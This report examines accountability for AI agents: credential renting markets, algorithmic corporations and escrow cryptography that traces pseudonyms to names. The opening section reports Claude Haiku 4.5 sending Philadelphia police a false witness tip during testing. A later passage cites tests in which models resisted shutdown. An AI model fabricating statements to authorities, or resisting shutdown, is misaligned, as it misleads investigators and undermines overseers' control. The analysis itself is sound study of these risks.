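On 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its developer, Anthropic, was testing it by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for witnesses. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, the page did not describe anyone.

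Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned from Anthropic on 7 October that software had written the tip, then found it in the website's records, where the system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. The tip had therefore gone unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic took another nine to tell the police, who called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

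Anthropic's logs supplied both links, since they recorded which model had filled in the form and Anthropic was itself the principal. The tip could be traced because Anthropic kept records, searched them and admitted what had happened. If another operator of the same model had kept no logs, or had stayed quiet, the police would have been left with an anonymous tip that appeared to come from a person. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems right for this tip, but only because a spam filter happened to catch it.

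The case also supports South and colleagues' distrust of limits written in ordinary language. Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, sign in anywhere, open accounts, give out personal details or send anything destructive. But, as Anthropic wrote in its report, "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A technical block on sending forms would have stopped the tip regardless of how the model interpreted its instructions. A delegation token would not have, because the police form did not require one. If the police required a personhood credential for tips, an agent without one could not submit the form. But that requirement might also deter witnesses who are afraid of being identified, and a murder inquiry needs their information.

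### Why a known principal may still not be liable

A court that knows who the principal is knows whom to hear from, but it must still decide whether that person is legally responsible. The Philadelphia police know who ran the model, but a claim for damages would require some loss, and nobody acted on the tip.

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, covers part of this. A principal is generally bound by acts they authorised and, under the doctrine of apparent authority, can also be bound by acts that an outsider reasonably believed they had authorised. South and colleagues discuss a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for wrong information from its own chatbot. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its service and the company was responsible for it. Attribution was easy in that case because nobody doubted that the chatbot was Air Canada's.

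Delegation tokens should make contract disputes easier to settle. If the seller could see Lena's €150 limit and sold her agent a €500 seat anyway, it would struggle to argue that it reasonably believed she had agreed. The record also protects the seller, because Lena cannot easily deny a purchase within the limit. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, also sometimes lets people escape the consequences of a mistake they made while dealing with an electronic agent, if the system offered no way to correct it.

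A token helps much less when the victim is a stranger. If Lena's agent published lies about a musician, the token would show that she had authorised only a ticket purchase. But the musician never relied on the token, and would have to show that Lena ordered the post or was careless in setting up or supervising the agent. How much supervision counts as reasonable is unsettled, and South and colleagues accept that ideas such as intent are hard to apply to autonomous software.

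### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses "thin" identity to mean tying every act of an AI system to a human principal. In its example, set in 2030, a user lets an AI assistant improve their home internet connection, and the assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. Nobody admits to running the version of the assistant recorded in the logs, and the small agents that probed the routers no longer exist, so the investigators cannot trace the access to a human principal.

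Signed delegation would solve much of that problem, but Arbel and colleagues think the law will also need "thick" identity, which means sorting AI systems into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals, so that the law can penalise the AI itself. They argue that penalties for principals have limits, because a principal may be abroad or unable to pay, and even a careful one cannot review every decision without losing the benefit of having an agent. They want the law to be able to punish an AI as well as its principal, just as it can punish both an employee who attacks a customer and the employer.

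A penalty deters an AI agent only if it obstructs that agent's goals. Arbel and colleagues compare this to twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets her way, the law has to punish both. Copies of an AI model could be like either pair. They cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, in which models that already resisted being shut down resisted more when told that no other copy existed. This suggests that the survival of copies affects how some models behave, but it doesn't establish where one agent ends and another begins.

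This approach is controversial among lawyers. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, holds that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Arbel and colleagues claim that AI systems pursue goals and respond to incentives, not that they are conscious. They built an online simulation in which real models respond to changing legal penalties. The simulation illustrates their claim, but it is weak evidence of how a model would behave when breaking the rules brought a large gain and was unlikely to be noticed.

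### Algorithmic corporations

They propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owner would give a managing AI system a master key, and that system could issue limited, revocable tokens to others, much as Lena's agent did. A bank would check the token before making a payment and would not need to know whether today's agent was the same as yesterday's. Investigators could trace any act back to the A-corp through the signatures, and a register would name the company's human owners.

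This would supply thin identity directly. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives. An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything, and in an A-corp it could lose both by breaking the law or by giving a key to another system with different aims. They expect managing systems to choose and monitor their sub-agents carefully, and they expect A-corps whose managing systems don't do this to run out of resources. Over time, each surviving A-corp would act as one coherent agent, so courts could penalise it without first settling how many AIs it contained.

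The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that companies run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly be useful for crime and could register wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could require registration for access to American customers and to computing power. That might work for a trading company, but an agent that only posts text doesn't need customers or much computing power.

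An A-corp's owners would also normally lose no more than they had invested. A person could put a risky agent into an A-corp with almost no money, leaving a victim with a named defendant that cannot pay. Courts can already make owners pay personally when they have put too little money into a company, and Arbel and colleagues want courts to do so readily for A-corps. Arbel and colleagues chose limited liability partly to attract users, but they expect that voluntary adoption will not be enough and that the law may have to require A-corps.

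Arbel and colleagues consider the objections that an AI could behave well only until it was strong enough to misbehave, and that A-corps would gradually take wealth and power from humans. Both seem serious for a scheme that gives AI systems property in order to control them. The incentives also assume that an agent has plans for its money. An agent with a single aim, such as ruining somebody's reputation, loses little if a court empties its account afterwards.

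The A-corp has a serious drawback for people who value pseudonyms. Its owners would be on a public register, so it amounts to a real-name rule for anyone who uses an agent. It would also do little about harmful acts that carry no signature, because Arbel and colleagues would not count an act as the company's unless an AI used the company's key. An agent could defame someone without using the key. Websites could refuse agents that don't sign, but they would first have to tell those agents apart from people, which is hard to do without something like a personhood credential.

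## Lending, renting and stealing credentials

A service cannot rely on a personhood credential alone to tell agents from people. A valid proof shows that its sender had a secret, *s*, that an issuer once approved. A person had to appear at enrolment to get that approval, but any program that holds *s* can produce the same proof a year later. Porcelli is careful to claim only that his design lets a site check that someone with an identity document vouches for the client, the software that connects to the site.

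### How a credential ends up in other hands

Lena might give her verified account to her own AI agent without telling the forum. The forum still correctly counts her as one person with one account, but other members believe they are talking to her. Adler and colleagues expect that a service that forbids such hand-overs would struggle to notice one made after sign-up. Open delegation, in which the agent shows Lena's signed permission, avoids deceiving the other members.

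She might instead rent the credential to a stranger. The forum then counts the stranger's agent as an extra person, and the stranger can rent from many other people too.

Someone might also coerce or deceive a credential holder. Ford's *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) lists coercion, identity loss and identity theft among the ways people could lose their democratic rights online. A deceived holder may not know that she has a credential. For example, she might do a quick task on a stranger's phone for a little cash, and the stranger keeps the credential's secret.

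Finally, a thief might copy *s* from her phone, or enrol in her name. According to Biometric Update's *Dark web identity trading in cheap full identity packs undermine biometric security*, criminals can buy a scan of someone's ID with a matching selfie for the price of a takeaway meal. They can also fool some live video checks with software that imitates a camera. If an issuer accepts the stolen ID and selfie, the real Lena will not be able to enrol later, because a credential already exists in her name.

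The service receives an equally valid proof whether a credential is stolen, used under coercion or rented, but the holders behave differently afterwards. A holder whose credential was stolen wants to cancel it, while a coerced holder may want to but be too afraid. A holder who is earning rent has an incentive to keep quiet and to renew the credential whenever the issuer asks, so defences against theft often do little to prevent renting.

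### The price of a rented crowd

Let *r* now stand for the rent, *p* for the chance of detection and *L* for the holder's loss if caught. A holder gains by renting out a credential when

*r* > *p* × *L*.

Groups in China were offering $30 for a World ID in 2023, according to Haig's *Worldcoin Pilots ‘Face Auth’ Account Verification To Prevent Fraud*. If a holder would lose access worth $500 to her if caught, renting out her credential for $30 pays as long as the chance of detection is below 6%. For someone who hardly uses the credential and values that access at $50, it pays at any chance below 60%. People with little use for a credential will therefore be the cheapest sellers, and buyers have no reason to deal with anyone else.

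An operator who needs *n* accounts pays about *n* × *r* if the service allows one account per credential, and about *n* × *r* / *k* if it allows *k*. The table compares these costs with the cost of passing a text-message check, using average prices for the year to July 2025 from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

| What the operator buys | Price each | Accounts from each | Number needed for 1,000 accounts | Total cost |
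|---|---|---|---|---|
| US phone verification | $0.26 | 1 | 1,000 | $260 |
| Japanese phone verification | $4.93 | 1 | 1,000 | $4,930 |
| World ID | $30 | 1 | 1,000 | $30,000 |
| World ID | $30 | 3 | 334 | $10,020 |
| World ID | $30 | 10 | 100 | $3,000 |

If each credential allows ten accounts, the operator pays less per account than it would using Japanese phone numbers. Accepting more issuers instead reduces the number of recruits the operator needs. With four issuers and three accounts per credential, each person can supply the earlier maximum of twelve accounts. The operator then needs only 84 recruits but still pays $10 per account if every credential costs $30.

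A broker can lower the cost per account by using each credential at many services. The same $30 World ID can open an account at a forum for one client and at a ticket seller for another. If the broker uses it at 115 services, each account costs about as much as a US phone verification. Unlinkable pseudonyms protect the broker, because no service can tell that the credential is also in use at the others.

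*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes judging a system by what an attacker pays for the second, third and *n*th approved key. Ideally, the first would be free and every later one infinitely expensive. The table assumes that the thousandth key costs the same as the second, but the price should rise once an operator has used up the cheapest sellers. The reports of World ID sales give only one price, so they don't show how quickly it would rise.

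The table also leaves out time. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) models the least an attacker must spend to keep the influence of *n* people for *T* periods. If the attacker can buy a resource once and reuse it, the cost grows more slowly than *n* × *T*. A thousand World IDs at $30 cost $30,000 whether the attacker uses them for a month or two years. If every period requires a fresh act by a separate person, and nobody can transfer that act, the cost grows at least in proportion to *n* × *T*. The paper puts World ID in this more secure group, but only to the extent that people cannot resell or share it and agents cannot automate its use, a condition that assumes away most of the problem.

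### World IDs for sale

The $30 price is weaker evidence than its wide coverage suggests. Gizmodo and CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* both took the story from the same Chinese outlet, BlockBeats, which described a trade in iris scans from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* noted that BlockBeats had not made clear whether the scans were genuine or had worked.

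The company replied that people were selling verified World IDs and not scans. In the version Haig describes, a seller looks into the Orb in person but registers the World ID to the buyer's app. The duplicate check doesn't prevent this, because the seller's iris is real and is registered only once. The company estimated that this had happened in "a few hundred instances" out of 1.7 million sign-ups. That is well under 0.1%, but it can include only the sales the company knew about.

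Buyers in 2023 also wanted the free tokens that came with an account, so the price is a poor guide to what a credential without tokens would sell for. It might be worth less at first, and much more once many services required it. Those requirements would also raise *L* for ordinary holders, though probably not for people who have no use for those services.

The trade continued after the company promised to deter it. In August 2024 Singapore's police arrested five people and seized more than 200 mobile phones (Singapore Police Force, *Four men and one woman arrested for suspected involvement*, 2024). By September they were investigating seven people (Wong, *7 under police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts*, 2024). The suspected offence was running a payment business without a licence, which carries up to three years in prison, not misusing a proof of personhood. The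 blockchain investigator ZachXBT has alleged more broadly that a black market in verified accounts has weakened World's ability to prove that users are human (EtherWorld, *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*). The arrests are better evidence of a market than this allegation, but they don't show how large it is.

### Idena's puppeteers

The best-documented case of renting comes from Idena, a blockchain network that tried to give every person one vote and one income. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers the network from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens, though the paper's findings are unfavorable to the network.

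Idena's members had to verify themselves again every one to three weeks. They all logged in at the same hour and had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles. Bots could not solve these puzzles at the time, and the shared schedule and short limit left members little time to run a second account. Idena also locked a fifth of each member's earnings as a stake. Anyone with the account's private key could withdraw the stake, which terminated the account, so a buyer could not trust a seller who might have kept a copy of the key.

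These rules discouraged outright sales, and operators turned to renting. They paid people to solve the puzzles and kept control of the keys. In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team about recruiting more than 500 people this way, and an Indonesian operator later had over 1,400 paid accounts. Some participants used altered software that hid the key from them. The median reward was $14 a session, for about 15 minutes' work. An operator could have paid an Indonesian participant Indonesia's median daily income of $5.74 and kept more than half of the reward.

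By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts on a network that had peaked at 15,778 accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues infer this from transaction patterns, such as many accounts in one pool sending money to the same place at the same time. The patterns are good evidence that the members of a pool didn't hold their own keys, but some might have knowingly agreed to that. The researchers think that is unlikely for the large pools, partly because they found nobody advertising such a service or complaining about one. Operators who controlled about 14% of the accounts admitted paying participants. An Egyptian operator's pictures showed children taking part, and it is unclear whether they were paid or thought it was a game.

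Idena paid people for holding accounts, so operators who rented those accounts could pay the rent out of the network's rewards. Without such rewards, an operator would need income from spam, ticket resale or political clients. World's tokens make it more like Idena in this respect. But renting would be harder to detect with an unlinkable credential than it was on Idena, where anyone could inspect the payments. A forum might never discover that 400 of its 1,000 member accounts were rented.

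### Phone numbers and verified accounts

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the *Science* paper behind the Cambridge figures, describes a larger and better-measured market, covering 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. Vendors keep banks of SIM cards and sell the codes that platforms text to new users. The average price of a code was $3.24 in Australia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. The University of Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID.

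Cheap verifications do not always work. The researchers' attempts to verify fake US Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. At the average US price of $0.26 per verification, with no refunds for failures, a 21% success rate would raise the cost per working account to $1.24.

These prices do not apply directly to credentials, because a vendor can get another SIM card without finding another person, but two other findings probably do. First, vendors can recover the cost of a SIM card by using it on hundreds of platforms, and a credential broker could do the same with a credential. Second, location matters when other users can see it. Prices for Telegram and WhatsApp accounts, which show a phone number, rose by an average of 12% and 15% before national elections, while Facebook and Instagram prices showed no link with elections.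 A fake Facebook account can come from any country. Similarly, a forum that accepts credentials from every country lets operators buy from the cheapest sellers in the world. The forum could accept only domestic issuers, but this would exclude foreigners.

Checking legal names does not end the trade either. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a Chinese-language shop that advertises TikTok accounts as already real-name verified, with 24-hour automatic delivery. The listing does not prove that the accounts work. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader claim that every real-name regime has produced a market in verified accounts. It cites only two studies, which is weak support for "every", but the older one, by Thomas and others, shows that researchers were already studying account markets in 2013.

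### What the defences cost

World's main defence against resale is a face check. Face Auth, which it began testing in September 2024, asks the user for a selfie and compares it with enrolment data stored on the same phone. World also uses selfies when a person authorises an AI agent, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*. It sells a version for video calls, which Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication but some aren’t buying it* describes as real-time proof of presence. A thief who has only the phone should fail such a check, but a willing seller can take the selfie whenever the buyer asks, so the check mostly means the buyer must also pay for the seller's time. World concedes in its white paper, which Ohlhaver and colleagues quote, that nobody can be sure a user's phone is running the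 right code or receiving a genuine camera image.

Honest holders have to take the selfies too, and Adler and colleagues worry that frequent checks will frustrate people who are less comfortable with technology, such as many older adults. They also warn that a dishonest service could fake a re-check to collect pictures of people's IDs.

When credentials expire quickly, a buyer has to keep paying the seller to renew them. If sellers want $5 for each monthly renewal, keeping 1,000 credentials for two years costs $120,000 on top of the original $30,000. Adler and colleagues suggest that some issuers may find short expiry easier than re-checking holders privately. But every honest holder also has to renew, and Idena's very short expiry interval did not prevent renting.

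An issuer can also require the phone to keep *s* in a chip that does not release it. Malware then cannot copy the secret, and a broker cannot load a hundred credentials onto one server. The seller can still hand over the phone or let the buyer control it remotely, at the added cost of a cheap handset. The phones seized in Singapore may have been used this way. The requirement disadvantages people who share a phone or cannot afford a suitable one, and anyone who breaks their phone has no backup of *s*.

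Tying the credential to something valuable, such as a deposit or a bank account, raises *L*. Idena's stake made buyers wary, but participants who had never seen their own keys gained no power from it, because the operator controlled the stake too. Thieves and bullies also have more reason to target a valuable credential, and a deposit large enough to deter a rich holder excludes people who are poor.

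Buyers may pay less for a credential that is easy to cancel, because the seller could take the $30, report a lost phone and get a replacement. Adler and colleagues similarly argue that a thief has less to gain from a credential that its owner can quickly revoke. But easy replacement also helps banned users return.

Services can limit each credential to one account. This raises the price per account, and Adler and colleagues expect scarcity to raise the resale price too, because people give up more when they sell their only credential. But the limit also prevents honest users from keeping a second persona. Services also need to limit posts or purchases, since an agent can keep a single account busy all day. They can look for accounts that are active at all hours, as MJ Rathbun's was, but an operator can program an agent to run only during office hours. Catching that agent requires monitoring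 all users more closely, and some night-shift workers will lose their accounts by mistake.

Penalties deter only people whom the authorities can punish. The Singapore Police Force warned account holders that they would be liable if someone misused an account they had given away or sold. If the chance of detection is 1%, the penalty has to exceed $3,000 to outweigh a rent of $30. Harsh penalties may also keep deceived holders from coming forward. Warnings require fewer resources. Idena added watermarks to its puzzle pages to alert people whose accounts others controlled, but they had little effect, perhaps because participants could not read them or did not care.

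### Relaying an agent's words

None of these defences stops a willing holder from passing on what an agent writes. Suppose the forum required Lena's own face and phone, with the camera running throughout. The agent could still write a post on a second screen for her to type in. However often the forum checked, it would correctly find Lena at the phone, but it could not observe how the words reached her.

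Such a strict rule would at least limit each person to their typing speed. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate Indonesia's median wage at $0.72 an hour. At that wage, paying someone to relay one message a minute would cost 1.2 cents a message, which a fraudster or a political campaign could afford. But most services would check only at sign-up or login, and the agent could then post directly.

Some relaying is also harmless or necessary. Adler and colleagues give the example of a man who can no longer speak fluently after a medical incident and uses AI to talk in his own voice. A test that rejected all machine-produced speech would exclude him.

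### When a trace ends at a straw principal

If a system can turn pseudonyms into names, tracing a rented credential gives the name of the person who enrolled. That person may be a straw principal who never controlled the agent. He et al., who helped build China's identity system for AI agents, acknowledge that an instigator can pay, coerce or impersonate a real person at the identity check. The trace then reaches the wrong person even though it works as designed. Cryptographic protection against framing does not help, because the link between that person and the agent is genuine. In the Chinese system, one identity check can cover any number of agents, so an instigator can use the same straw principal for many of them.

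Straws could be common among traced people even if they are rare among credential holders. Suppose brokers have rented out 1% of all credentials, and a rented credential is 100 times as likely as an ordinary one to lead to a court-ordered trace. About half of all traces would then identify a straw. These numbers are invented, but a higher trace rate for rented credentials is plausible because people planning serious harm have the strongest reason to use someone else's credential.

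The name is still a useful lead, because investigators can question the straw and follow payments and messages back to the recruiter. He and colleagues accept that finding the responsible party can require this further step, which no identity system performs. The search will be slow if the recruiter lives abroad, and a straw who was deceived may know almost nothing about the recruiter. A court should therefore treat a trace as evidence of who enrolled, and ask separately who controlled the agent. An untraceable credential would keep a straw from being accused, but it would also leave the victim without a lead.

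### Is it enough to limit scale?

Defenders of the credentials can extend Adler and colleagues' case for bounded credentials to lending, and argue that a few loans do not matter as long as nobody can create accounts by the thousand.

This argument is convincing where each fake account earns very little. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought 200 fake comments, or roughly five cents each. At that price, an account rented for $30 would have to post about 600 comments to cover its cost, and the business would lose money if the forum banned the account sooner. If the forum allowed ten accounts per credential, each account would need to post only 60.

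The argument is weaker where one account can earn more than the rent. A ticket tout who makes $40 on a pair of seats recovers the $30 rent at the first concert. In an online vote, 1,000 extra votes would cost $30,000, which a well-funded campaign might consider cheap.

On Idena, brokers also organised individual loans into large pools. The network limited the pools' political influence by giving each declared pool a single vote. Pools of more than 15 accounts therefore held only about 2.4% of the votes, despite holding 61% of the accounts. This worked because operators saved money by declaring their pools. A forum has no comparable way to persuade operators to reveal which accounts they rent.

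Limiting scale does not help someone harmed by a single account. MJ Rathbun's operator needed only one GitHub account, and even if GitHub had required a World ID, the operator might have been able to rent one for $30.

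## Cryptography that lets a pseudonym be traced to a name

Designers can make Lena's forum pseudonym, 7f3a, traceable to her name. Each time she uses her credential, her phone attaches an encrypted identifier, and several trustees each hold part of the decryption key. The forum still sees only the pseudonym. If enough trustees agree, they can decrypt the identifier and have the issuer look up her name, a step called opening. Cryptographers call this arrangement identity escrow. If GitHub had used such a system, Shambaugh might have learned who ran MJ Rathbun, provided he could persuade enough trustees and the operator had not rented someone else's credential.

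### How the idea developed

The idea of revocable anonymity began with digital cash. In the 1980s cryptographers worked out how a bank could sign electronic coins without seeing them, which made payments untraceable. According to Li, Galindo and Wang's *Auditable Credential Anonymity Revocation Based on Privacy-Preserving Smart Contracts* (2019), von Solms and Naccache were the first to point out that untraceable payments could make some crimes impossible to punish. Blackmail and money laundering were the usual examples. In *Digital Payment Systems with Passive Anonymity-Revoking Trustees* (1996), Camenisch, Maurer and Stadler proposed trustees who could identify the people behind a suspicious payment but took no part in ordinary ones.

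Group signatures, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, let any member of a group sign a message on the group's behalf. Outsiders can check that some member signed, but only the group's manager can tell which one. A traceable personhood credential works in much the same way, where the group is everyone who has enrolled. The drawback of the early schemes was that one manager both admitted members and unmasked them.

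*Identity Escrow* (Kilian and Petrank, 1998) applied the idea to identification. In one of its examples, a car park with an automatic gate needs to check that each driver has a permit, but needs to know who the driver is only if a crime such as a murder happens there. The driver gives the gate a sealed identity and a proof that an escrow agent could unseal it, so the car park can be sure that the sealed identity isn't blank before it lets the driver in.

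Kilian and Petrank also separated the escrow agent from the issuer. In one of their schemes, the agent needs only a public key and may not know that anyone has chosen it until a request arrives. Hardware holding its private key could sit in a bank vault until then. But this scheme is slow, and its issuer can impersonate any user. They acknowledged that their security arguments were informal and wrote that each should be prefaced with "Well, it sure looks to us that".

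In *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (2001), Camenisch and Lysyanskaya added tracing to a credential that people could use any number of times without anyone being able to link the uses. Earlier practical schemes had needed a new signature from the issuer for each use. In their system, the holder and the service agree for each transaction on a text stating when someone may trace it. They can allow "local" revocation, which reveals only the holder's pseudonym with the issuing organisation, or "global" revocation, which reveals who the holder is. The holder can also refuse both.

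The software mixes the agreed conditions into the encryption, so a service that later substitutes looser ones will fail the revocation manager's check. The manager still has to judge whether the conditions have been met, because the encryption can't verify that. Unmasking a pseudonym identifies whoever enrolled, even if someone else used the credential, so Camenisch and Lysyanskaya also tried to discourage lending. In an optional extension, anyone who lets a friend use one of their credentials once lets that friend use all of them.

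### The standard construction

The system needs a public group, which is a set of numbers with a rule for multiplying them, and a starting number *g*. Lena's identity handle is

*H* = *g*^*s*

where *s* is the secret behind all her pseudonyms. At enrolment she gives *H* to the issuer and proves that it comes from the secret in her commitment, and the issuer files her name under it. Working back from *H* to *s* means solving the discrete logarithm problem, which is impractical in a large, well-chosen group unless someone finds a new attack.

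The trustees share a private key *x*, which none of them holds whole, and publish *Y* = *g*^*x*. When Lena uses a service, the following happens:

1. Her phone picks a new random number *ρ* and calculates *c*₁ = *g*^*ρ* and *c*₂ = *H* × *Y*^*ρ*. This is ElGamal encryption, in which *Y*^*ρ* acts as a mask over the handle.
2. The phone extends its usual zero-knowledge proof to show that the ciphertext (*c*₁, *c*₂) contains *g*^*s*, for the same *s* that produced her pseudonym.
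3. The service checks the proof and stores the ciphertext beside the pseudonym. Since *ρ* is new each time, two services that compare ciphertexts find nothing in common.
4. If the trustees accept a request to open the account, each uses its share of *x* to calculate a partial decryption, and proves that it used the correct share. Any *t* of the *n* trustees can combine their results to remove the mask. The issuer then looks up *H* in its directory.

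Without the proof, Lena could encrypt a random number or a neighbour's handle, and nobody would notice until the trustees tried to open it.

The directory itself reduces privacy. Adler and colleagues suggested that an issuer could avoid recording which credential each person received, but an issuer that supports opening has to keep that record.

### Two of three trustees open a pseudonym

The arithmetic can be checked in a very small group, where multiplying two whole numbers means taking the remainder of their ordinary product after division by 23. The powers of 2 take eleven different values before they repeat, because 2^11 is 2,048, or 89 × 23 + 1, which leaves a remainder of 1.

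| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

Exponents therefore wrap around at 11, so that 2^20 equals 2^9, which is 6.

Let Lena's secret be 8, which makes her handle 2^8 = 3. Let the trustees' private key be 6, which makes their public key 2^6 = 18. To divide the key so that any two of three trustees can use it, the set-up procedure picks a random number, here 10, and gives trustee *i* the share

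6 + 10*i*, reduced modulo 11.

The shares are 5, 4 and 3.

Lena's phone picks *ρ* = 4. It calculates *c*₁ = 2^4 = 16 and the mask 18^4 = 4, then multiplies her handle by the mask to get *c*₂ = 3 × 4 = 12. The forum stores the pair (16, 12).

To open it, the trustees raise 16 to the power of their shares. Trustee 1 gets 16^5 = 6 and trustee 2 gets 16^4 = 9. Their shares, 5 and 4, give back the key as 2 × 5 − 4 = 6, so they combine their results in the same proportions:

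6² / 9 = 36 / 9 = 4.

That is the mask, and 12 / 4 = 3 is Lena's handle. Trustees 2 and 3 would get the same mask. Trustee 3 computes 16^3 = 2, and combining this with trustee 2's 9 gives 9^3 / 2^2 = 16 / 4 = 4.

Trustee 1's share of 5 reveals nothing by itself, because all eleven possible keys fit it equally well. If the key were 0, the random number would have been 5; if the key were 1, it would have been 4; and so on. Each key would also give a different mask, so Lena's handle could still be any of the eleven numbers in the group.

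In a group this small, the public key reveals the secret key, because anyone can look up 18 in the table and find the exponent 6. Real systems use groups with about 2^255 elements, where no such table is possible. Their trustees also generate the secret key jointly and never reassemble it, so nobody ever knows the whole key. In the example, the trustees recovered the mask 4, which opens one ciphertext, without reconstructing the key 6, which would open every ciphertext.

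### Protecting innocent people

Opening a message to the wrong name could ruin an innocent person. Cryptographers therefore want non-frameability, which means that nobody, not even a dishonest issuer colluding with dishonest trustees, can produce a message that opens to someone who did not send it. *Foundations of Group Signatures* (Bellare, Shi and Zhang, 2004) formally defines this property for groups that people can join over time. Its model also requires the opener to give a publicly checkable proof that it named the right member.

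Opening reveals Lena's handle but not her secret, which is her main protection. Trustees who know that her handle is 3 still cannot write a new post in her name, because the proof requires *s*. The proof must also cover the ciphertext, since ElGamal ciphertexts are easy to alter. Anyone who doubles *c*₂ also doubles the handle that the trustees recover, from 3 to 6, and 6 could belong to a stranger. The proof fails if the ciphertext has been altered, so the trustees know to reject it.

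The directory needs separate protection, because a dishonest issuer could file someone else's handle under Lena's name. Kilian and Petrank sketched a remedy in which the certificate naming a user also contains that user's signature, which ties the name to a value that only the user can prove they know. *Foundations of Dynamic Group Signatures* (Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig, 2025) examines which guarantees hold when the issuer and the opener may each be dishonest and share no trusted register. But no definition of this kind protects someone whose secret a thief has copied, because opening the thief's posts reveals the victim's name.

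### Recording and limiting openings

Li and colleagues object to systems in which a single judge can lift anonymity. The judge and the issuer could identify users without those users being able to tell. The judge might also be unavailable or under an attacker's control. They propose instead keeping the tracing key in a program that runs in protected hardware on a blockchain. Each tracing request leaves a permanent public entry. Its contents stay encrypted, but an inspector can look for suspicious patterns, such as an issuer making hundreds of requests in a week.

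This makes abuse visible without preventing it. Li and colleagues count it as an advantage that the program can always trace a pseudonym to a name on request, while a judge may be offline. But a judge can also refuse a bad request. Users must also trust the hardware.

An opening should also expose no more than the case requires. In the standard construction, the trustees decrypt one ciphertext at a time, and someone who has learned Lena's handle cannot recognise it inside her other ciphertexts. Some group signature schemes add an authority called an admitter, which must release a key for a particular message before the opener can identify who signed it.

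### VeilFL's two committees

*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) divides opening into two stages, so that a system can recognise a repeat offender before anyone learns a name. They designed it for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared AI model without handing over their data. An anonymous participant might send an oversized update that distorts the model, or two updates in one round. One oversized update could be an accident, so naming the participant straight away might be too harsh.

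When a public log confirms a fault, a tracing committee opens the ciphertext that came with the update. This produces the participant's handle, but the issuer's directory does not list people by that handle. The log only counts faults under the handle until they reach an agreed number *q*. An identification committee with different members then uses its own key to convert the handle into a directory entry.

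For an example in the same small group, suppose the identification committee's private key is 2, so its public key is 2² = 4. At enrolment, Lena raised 4 to the power of her secret, 8, and got 9. The issuer filed her name under 9. The tracing committee recovers her handle, 3, which matches nothing in the directory. The identification committee squares it and gets 9.

The design provides each of the protections in some form. Neither committee can act with fewer members than its threshold. Lena's accepted updates stay unlinkable even after the committees have identified her for others. The log records faults, partial decryptions and requests for identification. On a laptop processor, the computation for each stage took under 2 milliseconds with two of three committee members and under 4.3 milliseconds with five of nine, excluding network delays. Any slowness in a real system would come from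 deciding whether to identify someone.

That decision is harder for a forum than for VeilFL. The log can verify a duplicate update itself, because both copies carry the same pseudonym for that round. It cannot repeat the private check on an update's size, so it relies on signatures from two servers that Mishra and colleagues assume to be honest. Software is even less able to verify whether a post is defamatory. A rule that required three faults before revealing a name would also not have helped Shambaugh, who had reason to want a name after one post.

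The requirement of *q* faults also restrains only an honest identification committee. The committee's calculation gives the same answer whether the log contains *q* faults or none, and Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that "the exponentiation itself does not enforce this rule". Their design is not meant to withstand a corrupted quorum, meaning enough dishonest committee members to reach the threshold.

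### VeilAudit's public record

*VeilAudit* (Qiao, Dong and Gondal, 2025) applies escrow to payments that cross from one blockchain to another. Each payment leaves a tag on a separate audit chain. The tag contains the user's long-term public key, encrypted to a committee, and a proof that all parts of the tag belong to the same user. To have a tag opened, an auditor files a request with a case number and evidence. If at least *t* committee members approve, the system records who approved and when, the members decrypt the key, and the chain publishes the result. Regulators then match the key with identity records held elsewhere. The revealed key cannot sign anything, so nobody can use it to impersonate the user.

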